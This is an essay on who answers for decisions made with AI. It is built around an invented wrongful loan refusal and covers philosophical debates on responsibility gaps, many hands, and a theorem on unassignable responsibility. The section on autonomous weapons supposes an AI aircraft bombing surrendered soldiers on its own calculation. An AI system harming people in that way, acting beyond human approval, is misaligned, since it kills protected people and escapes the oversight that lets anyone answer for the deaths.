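# Human Responsibility and Accountability for Decisions Made with AI

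## Who stands behind an automated decision

Human responsibility for decisions made with AI concerns which people and organisations must answer for a decision that an AI system makes, or helps to make, about someone. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, public agencies to check benefit claims, hospitals to read scans and armed forces to identify targets. Political theorists were asking the same question about large government departments by 1980, and philosophers were asking it about ordinary software by the 1990s. It has become more pressing as software has taken over more of the work. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without approval of each step, so it can act many times before any person looks at what it did.

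In everyday speech, "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" mean nearly the same thing. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from treating them as interchangeable. An invented example makes them easier to distinguish.

### An invented loan refusal

A lender scores applicants' financial records with a model it bought from another company, and refuses anyone who scores below 600. One applicant scores 570. A reviewer on the lender's staff opens the case and confirms the refusal after 40 seconds. But the applicant's file included somebody else's late payment, which lowered the score by 45 points. The correct score was 615, above the lender's cutoff.

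Nothing in the model broke. It computed a score from a false record, exactly as its designers intended. The company that built it is the developer (the EU's AI Act says "provider"), the lender that uses it is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person. Between them stand the people and organisations that had a hand in the refusal:

- the developer, which decided how heavily a late payment counts;
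- the data supplier, which put a stranger's late payment in the applicant's file;
- the lender's board, which approved the purchase of the model and the cut-off of 600;
- the manager, who runs the review desk and sets its workload;
- the human reviewer, who had the power to override the refusal and confirmed it.

### Blame, answering and paying

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an outcome. It concerns a person and what they did, and it can hold even if nobody ever finds out.

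The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get people redress without any formal power to punish. Transparency alone does not meet his definition. If the lender published its model's error rate, it would be more open, but it would become accountable only when the applicant or a complaints body could ask where the 570 came from, reject a poor answer and bring about consequences for the lender.

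Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. If the applicant had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, liability determines who pays the difference.

Each of these can exist without the others. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out that people may be accountable for a harm they did not directly cause, because they have the money, the ability to explain or the senior position. A chief executive who has to explain the loan refusal may never have heard of the applicant. In *Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Da Silva (2024) borrows a similar distinction from Philip Pettit, between deserving blame and being the one who "carries the can". Under strict liability, which does not require proof that anyone was careless, a firm can owe money even if nobody there did anything wrong.

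Someone can also deserve blame without being held accountable. Suppose a clerk at the data supplier had noticed the false late payment months earlier and left it because correcting it meant paperwork. The clerk deserves some blame, but is not held accountable if nobody ever asks about it. Compensation can likewise come without an explanation. If the lender pays the applicant to drop a complaint and explains nothing, the false entry stays in the file, where the next lender can see it. So even a sound argument that nobody deserves blame for a decision leaves open who has to explain it and who has to pay.

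### How a chain of command works

Inside an organisation, each level authorises the one below it and can require it to account for its decisions. At the lender, the board authorises the manager to run the review desk, and the manager authorises the reviewer to confirm or override refusals. The manager can ask the reviewer about the 40 seconds, and the board can ask the manager why 40 seconds was normal. Bovens describes the same pattern in parliamentary government, where voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and each owes an account to those who delegated to them. Everyone in the middle is a forum for those below and an actor towards those above.

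A person who delegates a task remains accountable for it. A manager who assigns the review of applicants' files to a member of staff is still accountable for the reviews, and also becomes accountable for the choice of person, the instructions and the time allowed. If delegation transferred accountability, managers could escape it by passing every risky task to junior staff, and applicants would have to deal with whoever had the least power to correct mistakes.

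The same holds when the delegate is software. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, and so brings accountability for the outcome. Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

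A software link in the chain differs from a human one. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), the difference is when accountability affects conduct. A human operator knows that consequences may follow, and that knowledge steadies the operator's conduct before anything goes wrong. With an AI system, the inquiry and the penalties happen outside the process that selected the action. The lender can question its reviewer, but it can only test, correct or replace its model. It cannot call the model to account in Bovens's sense, so whoever put the model there has to answer in its place. Long chains make this harder. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when one agent passes a request to a second and the second to a third, each may act as "an unthinking router", and a small misunderstanding of what the human wanted can be passed far down the chain.

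The chain of command also covers only people inside the organisation. The developer and the data supplier are tied to the lender by contract, so the lender's board cannot summon the data supplier's clerk. The applicant may have no contract with either company. An outside forum, such as a regulator or a court, has to question those companies about their part in the decision.

### What blame requires

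Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the action and known enough about what they were doing. On one standard view, having control means that the person could have acted otherwise. The encyclopedia's general entry, *Moral Responsibility*, also describes this view.

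Philosophers disagree about what the knowledge condition requires. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, blaming him seems inappropriate. Philosophers have proposed that blame requires him to have been aware of his action, its moral significance, its possible consequences and some alternative to it, though not all of them accept the whole list. They also disagree about whether he must have foreseen a broken arm or only that someone would get hurt.

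Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, or missed a clear warning sign above the button, most philosophers hold that he is to blame for his ignorance, so it does not excuse him. The question then becomes whether he understood the risk when he threw the booklet away.

The lender's reviewer could override the decision, and so had control in at least a minimal sense, but did not know that the late payment was someone else's. Whether the reviewer is to blame therefore depends on whether they should have known. If the file showed a name or address that did not match, and the reviewer scrolled past it, they seem culpable for not knowing. If the screen showed only a score and a recommendation, or the workload left less than a minute for each case, the fault lies with whoever designed the screen or set the pace. Nobody at the data supplier foresaw this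 particular refusal, but anyone who matches records for a living knows that some matches are wrong, and that may count as foresight on the looser reading.

### Many hands

Even in this simple case, it is hard to say which of the five should take the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that because many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People also inherit rules they did not write and leave before the results come in. Bovens calls this an "interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

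Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility when many people contributed to a decision. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do, which avoids having to sort out what each individual did. It can hold the head of the organisation answerable for everything done below them. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which is quick but usually unfair. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which Bovens considers morally far more adequate for deciding on sanctions, though it requires the most detailed inquiry.

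Thompson has long defended judging individuals. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017) he applies two tests: whether a person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In the loan case, almost everyone involved meets the causal test. With a correct record, the applicant scores 615. If the developer had set the deduction for a late payment at 15 points, the applicant would have scored 600 and passed despite the false entry. The applicant would also have passed if the board had set the cut-off at 570, yet a cut-off of 600 need not be wrong. Thompson replies that being a cause only makes a person a candidate for responsibility. To single someone out, one has to ask what their position required of them and whether they fell short of it.

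Thompson also rejects the common office excuse that somebody else would have done the same. If that excused one reviewer who confirmed a refusal, it would excuse every colleague who would have confirmed it too, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had no other act been sufficient to produce that outcome. He also holds managers responsible for a mistake they did not know about if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. He concedes that the harm in a large disaster can exceed the sum of the individual faults. He proposes appointing people in advance to oversee the organisation's design, so that someone is responsible if a known weakness is not repaired.

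*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, by Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues, revisits a 1996 essay in which Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. One is the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. The others are that people treat "bugs" as natural hazards, that they use the computer as a scapegoat, and that software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. Machine learning adds more contributors. One group frames the task and gathers the data, others choose and train a model, and others monitor it in use. They often start from a model that another company trained, which itself had many contributors. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing the resulting harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

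The standard example of how hard it can be to assign responsibility is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. It reports that the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person, which does not mean that nobody was at fault. When many people contribute to a harm, someone may be responsible but hard to identify. This differs from a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions.

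### Where the human sits

Each person's place in the process determines what they could have known or done. A person may approve each decision before it takes effect, as the lender's reviewer did. A person may monitor a system that acts by itself and step in when something looks wrong, like a supervisor who can stop a refusal as it goes out. Or people may only set the rules, as the board did with the cut-off, and never see a case.

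The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI use three labels that correspond roughly to these positions: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The law firm Kramer Levin, in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, describes them as different degrees of oversight. For example, "in the loop" means, according to *Human Agency and Oversight*, that a human can intervene in every decision, which is less than approving every decision. Requiring approval of each step would defeat the purpose of using AI agents, and the Singapore framework asks organisations to define significant checkpoints at which a human must approve, as FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* reports. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees data protection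 in the EU's own institutions, advises more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low.

An organisation chart does not show whether a person or an automated system makes the decision in practice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a process as automated in effect if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Its examples include Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent out welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff formally had to review the notices, but many processed them without proper review while working under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

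The lender's reviewer may have been in the same position. In forty seconds, the reviewer could compare 570 with 600 but probably couldn't ask whose late payment it was. If so, the reviewer approved each decision on paper, but the board's cut-off and the developer's model determined the outcome. The reviewer's name on the file would then be weak evidence of who should answer for the decision.

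## The case that some harms leave nobody justly to blame

If the reviewer is a poor candidate for blame, we can look further up the chain, to the manager, the board or the developer. Some philosophers argue that with certain machines, we would find nobody we could justly blame, however thoroughly we looked.

### A machine that keeps learning

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. An operator who follows the manual knows what the machine will do, and so is responsible for the result. If the machine does something the manual does not describe, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

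A machine that goes on learning after its sale does not fit this rule. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and a missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift has not broken down. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors, and its settings are no longer the ones the manufacturer gave it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

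1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the machine.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it has better information than its operator, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
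4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
5. Conclusion: there will be more and more harms for which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and on how much a person must be able to predict to be blamed. The lift's manufacturer cannot foresee this delay on this floor, but knows that some lifts will sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias writes in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, and so it does not help to settle who is responsible. He does not explain why blame should require more than knowledge of the risk.

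In another of his examples, the programmer did foresee the kind of error that occurs. A program looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and its programmer has made it lean towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. As a result, a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis. If the programmer is blameless, it is because the trade-off was reasonable.

Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the article. His premises are about knowledge and control, so they support a conclusion about blame. They do not show that nobody should pay, because strict liability does not require fault.

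### A weapon that picks its own targets

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion about weapons by ruling out each candidate for blame. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an AI system, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI system does it.

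The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. A system that learns from experience may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but he rejects it for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the attack without determining it. He thinks it unfair to punish an officer for a decision the officer did not control, whatever the law of command responsibility permits.

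The last candidate for blame is the machine. Blaming it makes sense only if punishing it does, and Sparrow holds that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that could move other people to sympathy or remorse. Scrapping an aircraft does not cause such suffering. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death.

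Sparrow holds that fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths a war causes, out of respect for the enemy. Using an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs either the people it kills, if nobody answers for their deaths, or the officer who takes the blame. He compares using these weapons to sending children into battle. Child soldiers act too independently for their commanders to control them, but understand too little to bear the blame themselves.

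The argument depends on a machine in the same position as the child, and it is not clear that anyone has built one. Sparrow concedes that the weapons of 2007 raised no new problem of this kind, and that the sense in which an autonomous weapon "could" do otherwise must "remain somewhat mysterious". Under Sparrow's distinction, a system that is only hard to predict, like Matthias's lift, belongs with artillery. Sparrow also accepts that requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armed forces to drop that requirement as combat speeds up and enemies attack the communication links it depends on.

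### What the loan case lacks

The wrongly refused loan leaves no such gap, because anyone who can open the file can trace the error to the data supplier, which could have checked whose late payment it was. The supplier, the board and the reviewer share the blame, though it may be difficult to decide how much each deserves.

Da Silva discusses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's test for a true gap. Something that is only minimally an agent must do the harm, nobody must be responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Floods and landslides fail the first condition. Someone whose house is destroyed by a storm may want a person to blame, but if everyone took reasonable precautions, it would be unreasonable to expect one.

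The loan case has to change a good deal to meet this test. Suppose the applicant's file is accurate, and the model keeps learning from repayments after the lender installs it. Over a few weeks it starts to give lower scores to people who shop late at night, and the lender refuses an applicant who works night shifts and would have repaid in full. A loan officer who turned someone down for shopping at night would deserve blame. Suppose also that the developer had tested for every fault it had reason to expect, the board had insisted on a proper trial, and the reviewer had time to look but the pattern was too faint to see in one file.

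If any of these people had been careless, there would be someone to blame and no gap. Even if all of them took care, it is debatable whether a scoring model counts as a minimal agent. The developer also knew that the model would wrongly refuse some people, though not whom or why. Many who deny the gap believe that such general foresight is enough for blame. If they are right, the revised case has no gap either.

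### Four things that can go missing

Matthias and Sparrow both worry about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this focus is too narrow because AI can also weaken other kinds of responsibility. They distinguish four gaps.

The gap Matthias describes is a culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. One example is a crash involving an automated car. The driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, a licensing agency and the other drivers whose data trained the system all had some part in it. The crash was avoidable, but none of them could have predicted or prevented it alone.

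A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient the reasons for it. The patient may only want to understand the diagnosis, not to blame anybody.

A public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe explanations to what Bovens calls a forum. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from the caseworker to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies that the public cannot question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American states that used contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits. When the software failed, some contractors could not or would not explain why.

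An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that protecting people's privacy is not her job. Another is a soldier who knows the law of war but has had too little training on a new weapon to use it lawfully.

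Da Silva objects to grouping these gaps together, because closing one can leave another open. If the doctor's system came with a good explanation of its output, the patient would understand the diagnosis, but there might still be nobody to blame for a mistake. The manager's case counts against there being a culpability gap, because if she should have known that privacy was her job, she is to blame for the harm that followed.

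Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that responsibility gaps can arise without machines that learn, or without any machines at all. Da Silva recounts Philip Pettit's example of a committee of three that must decide whether to cut everyone's pay to fund safety measures. The cut goes ahead only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. If each member says no to a different question, every question passes by two votes to one, and the cut goes ahead although all three members oppose it. Each member can point to a consistent voting record and deny responsibility for the result.

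### Whether a gap is a bad thing

John Danaher points out in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that the law could compensate people whom robots injure by imposing strict liability, by making one party liable for the acts of another, or by setting up a public insurance fund. He thinks the desire to see someone punished is much harder to satisfy.

He argues that the spread of robots will produce retribution gaps, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves it. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment, and many philosophers think they are right to. He expects robots to cause more and more harm, so people will want to punish the robots or the companies behind them. But he thinks neither will deserve it.

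Danaher relies on psychology for the first step. In experiments, people will accept a personal loss to punish someone who breaks a group's rules. Studies by Carlsmith and Darley suggest that people base the punishment on how bad the act was and how much the offender was to blame, and care less about deterrence.

Danaher holds that people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. So there can be a retribution gap without a responsibility gap. A developer who was slightly careless deserves some blame and may owe compensation, but does not deserve the punishment that an angry public wants. The public's anger is weak evidence that anyone deserves to be its target. According to Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, a key question in the debate is the old one of how much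 weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome when every option wrongs someone. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two dying patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Whichever patient the doctor saves, the duty to the other remains, and the doctor may regret the choice for years.

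Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, which means ignoring part of the truth. They can take responsibility and live with it, and risk punishment for a choice that had no right answer. Or they can delegate the choice. Delegating to another person mostly moves the burden, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Delegating to a machine could relieve the doctor without burdening anyone else, but only if people accept that nobody will bear the blame for the result.

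He limits the claim to some cases and concedes that some designs make the burden heavier. A hospital that has to write down in advance how much a patient's age should count has made the tragic choice itself, for many patients at once. The argument does not excuse the lender, because no values were in conflict when it refused the applicant, and with an accurate record there was a right answer.

### An impossibility theorem

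A gap can be partial. Da Silva defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility a harm seems to call for and how much the people involved can fairly bear. He cites the ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual's fault serious enough to justify a penalty that seemed adequate.

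Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to calculate when some responsibility must be left over. They model groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and divide the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. An acceptable division has to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** an agent gets a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
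- **Foreseeability bound:** an agent's share cannot exceed the probability of that type of outcome, given the agent's action and what it knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one agent's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only where humans and AI form a feedback loop. In the hospital example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's response goes back to the diagnostic model. C_min is the smallest loop that contains at least one human and one AI agent, and |C_min| is the number of its members, here three.

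The other ingredient is autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure how often an AI agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They score each from 0 to 1 and multiply the two scores. L is the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops.

The proof concerns outcomes that arise only from the interaction inside the smallest loop. Attributability rules out any share of responsibility for anyone outside that loop. Every member of the loop depends on an AI agent whose behaviour is partly hidden from the others, and Tibebu and Shemtaga derive from this that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − L. The foreseeability bound then limits each member's share to 1 − L, so the shares total at most |C_min| × (1 − L). Completeness requires them to total 1, which is impossible when L is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|.

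For a loop of three, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. One invented example is a trading system with a smallest loop of three and an L of 0.7. Each member can carry at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the three can carry at most 0.9 together, and at least a tenth belongs to nobody. More audits would not help unless they also reduced the agents' autonomy. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

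The theorem does not cover the original loan case because that case has no loop. The score goes to the reviewer, and the refusal goes to the applicant. If the model adjusted its score in response to the reviewer while the case was still open, the two would form a loop with a threshold of 0.5.

### What the theorem establishes

The theorem concerns methods that assign each agent an individual share of responsibility. Courts can already hold several defendants jointly liable for one harm without dividing the liability among them. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge this and add that the impossibility result no longer holds if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

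The term "single agents" includes software. The hospital example has an L of 0.175, far below the threshold, so by their standard an acceptable division exists. But the physician can carry at most 0.825 of the responsibility for an outcome that arises inside the loop. The other 0.175 has to go to the two AI systems, which, in Sparrow's view, nobody can meaningfully blame.

The proof assigns no responsibility to the people who set up the loop, because an outsider's action cannot change the equations that describe how the members behave. But it can change their inputs. A board that moves a cut-off, or a manager who halves the time for each review, affects what happens in a loop without belonging to it.

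The foreseeability bound conflicts with completeness even without AI. Suppose a driver speeds down an empty, icy street, knowing there is a one in twenty chance of hitting a garden wall, and hits it. Nobody else contributed, so completeness requires the driver's share of responsibility to be 1, but the bound limits it to 0.05. Most people would put all the blame on the driver. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that responsibility can always be fully assigned where there is no loop, as in this case. But their argument assumes that the agents' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, and here they add up to 0.05. The conflict comes from using a probability as a ceiling on blame, when someone who knowingly takes a small risk can be entirely to blame for the result.

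The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a blend of a part that follows human wishes and a part that doesn't, or something close to it, and that the loop settles into a stable state. The inference from hidden behaviour to poor foresight is doubtful, because a common outcome is easy to predict even when the separate actions behind it are not.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups of five humans and five AI agents. Among groups with a loop, every group above the threshold had responsibility left over, and no group below it did. This was guaranteed, because the threshold is defined as the point at which their formula for the leftover share rises above zero. They describe the experiments as a check on the model's internal consistency and say the next step is to estimate autonomy in systems that organisations use.

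## The case that a responsible person can still be found

In the altered loan case, everyone took care, but the model still learned to give a low score to a night-shift worker who would have repaid. The most direct argument against a responsibility gap here is that the developer knew enough to be responsible, even without knowing whom the model would wrongly refuse.

### Knowing what kind of harm to expect

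*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, defends this view using the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car during the seizure, but knew before setting off that one was possible, could weigh that risk, and chose to drive. According to the chapter, that is enough for responsibility. The same goes for a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, or the owner of a self-driving car. Neither can predict when or where an accident will happen, but both know, or should know, that such machines sometimes kill civilians or hit cyclists.

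The chapter also uses Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. If a child soldier kills civilians, most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible, even though the officer could not control what the child did next.

Both examples are persuasive partly because they involve a wrong that comes before the harm. Arming a child is wrong whatever the child goes on to do, and a driver who risks a seizure sounds reckless. If a doctor had cleared the driver after ten years without a seizure, it would be much less obvious that the driver was to blame. Every driver knows that cars kill children, yet few people blame a careful driver who hits one. So foreseeing a type of harm seems to be enough for blame only when taking the risk was unreasonable. The chapter partly avoids this problem by counting people as responsible if they are candidates for punishment, whether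 or not they should be punished. It also accepts that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### What a machine's autonomy excuses

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, puts the burden of proof on those who believe in responsibility gaps. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle alone and cannot predict with any precision what it will do. She sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though the vehicle acted autonomously. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious.

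Königs then argues that believers in the responsibility gap need an example of conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine did the damage, but deserves none because the machine was autonomous. Carelessness does not qualify, because it deserves blame in both cases. Proper care does not qualify either. Someone who maintains and operates a crane properly is not to blame if it drops its load, and nobody calls that a responsibility gap. Königs claims only that nobody has specified when gaps occur, not that they are impossible.

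A believer in the responsibility gap could use Himmelreich's test to answer that the model should be compared with a human who had done the same thing, not with a crane. Königs objects that the result depends on which human we imagine. A loan officer who refused the night-shift worker out of distaste for people who shop at midnight would deserve blame. An officer who had found what looked like a real pattern in thousands of repayment records and applied it in good faith might not. The model acted more like the second officer, so the test supports the gap less than it first appears to.

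Königs's challenge concerns cases where nobody is responsible at all. It does not rule out the partial gaps Da Silva describes, where people bear some responsibility but too little to match the harm. For example, an engineer who skips one of a hundred tests on a vehicle is only slightly careless, but the vehicle may go on to kill ten people.

Whether there is too little blame in that case depends on whether people deserve more blame when they cause more harm. Suppose two engineers skip the same test and only one engineer's vehicle kills anyone. If they deserve the same blame, then blame depends on the risk they took, and the ten deaths do not call for more of it. Many people would blame the unlucky engineer more, and on their view there is a shortfall. Königs distinguishes blame from a moral duty to compensate for damage one has caused, so even if the two engineers deserve equal blame, only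 the one who caused damage would have that duty.

### Many hands again

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap is one of two older problems, depending on how we understand the agency of AI systems. Either it is the problem of many hands, or we have to stop looking for a responsible individual and accept that a collective can be responsible.

The first option does not cover every case. Königs has his engineer work alone to exclude the problem of many hands. If she had tested her vehicle thoroughly and it had still hurt someone, people could disagree about whether she was to blame, even though no one else had worked on it.

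The second option helps when the fault lies in how an organisation works. A lender might let its model keep learning because each department assumed another was checking it. Even if no single employee did much wrong, it still makes sense to blame the lender. But an organisation that took every reasonable precaution is no more at fault than a careful person would be.

### A problem of risk, not blame

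Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is control, because autonomous machines should be built so that their level of risk is morally acceptable, and some will not be. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the usual concept defective, and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

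An advantage of this approach is that people can answer its questions before anyone gets hurt. The lender could ask how many sound applicants the model is likely to refuse, how far its scores may drift in a month, and who would notice. But someone can still be to blame, because whoever releases a model that is riskier than it should be takes an unreasonable risk. If the risk is acceptable, the remaining harms are accidents. Blame therefore depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the people who decide that rarely bear the risk. For example, the lender saves money on every automated decision, but a wrong refusal hurts the applicant.

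### Whether a gap would matter

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Königs argues that even if responsibility gaps exist, they are not much to worry about, because blame's purposes can be served in other ways. One purpose is to stop people from repeating a wrong, but a programmer can prevent a repetition by repairing the faulty system, without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral also does. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) goes further and argues that the practice of blaming people is already so flawed that AI does not make it significantly worse.

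In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne replies to Königs that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Their disagreement is partly about words. Königs defines a gap as the absence of a responsible person because of a machine's autonomy, and treats the public's wish to hold someone to account as optional. For Champagne, the word “gap” already implies that something is missing.

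The argument about repairs has a more practical weakness. A programmer can fix the system, but someone has to be obliged to find the fault and pay for the work, because a company that isn't accountable to anyone has less reason to look for faults.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame, but hold that certain people still have to take responsibility. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) starts with a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, yet we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they merely told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents.

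Goetze explains this by what he calls moral entanglement. The parents' past actions shaped how the child behaves, so it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. He thinks developers are similarly entangled with their systems. Even when a system learns its own rules, its developers chose the training data, defined success and decided when the training was finished. So when the system causes harm, they should take on some of the duties that a guilty person would have, by apologising, explaining what happened, helping to make amends and changing the system.

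Goetze prefers this to strict liability, which can get a victim paid but leaves open what the people who pay should feel or say. His approach also builds on duties that people already recognise. Its weak point is his claim that those duties are stronger the more central the connection is to a person's identity. That is plausible for parents, but it suggests that an engineer who lives for her work owes victims more than a colleague who treats the same work as just a job. Goetze also appeals to professional duty, which doesn't depend on how anyone feels about their work. But he concedes that professional bodies in computing enforce their codes weakly. An expelled engineer can carry on working, unlike a doctor who loses the right to practise.

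Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, instead bases the duty to answer for a harm on what people did. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver should not be blamed, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is "strictly" answerable, meaning that he owes the family an answer even though he did nothing wrong. More generally, Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

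To support this, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason to do something does not disappear when we fail to do it. A parent who promised to take the children to the beach today but cannot should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in another way or at least apologise. Likewise, the driver had a reason to keep the child safe and, having failed, should do the next best thing. Kiener concedes that the argument is not conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker rejects its conclusion because he holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's.

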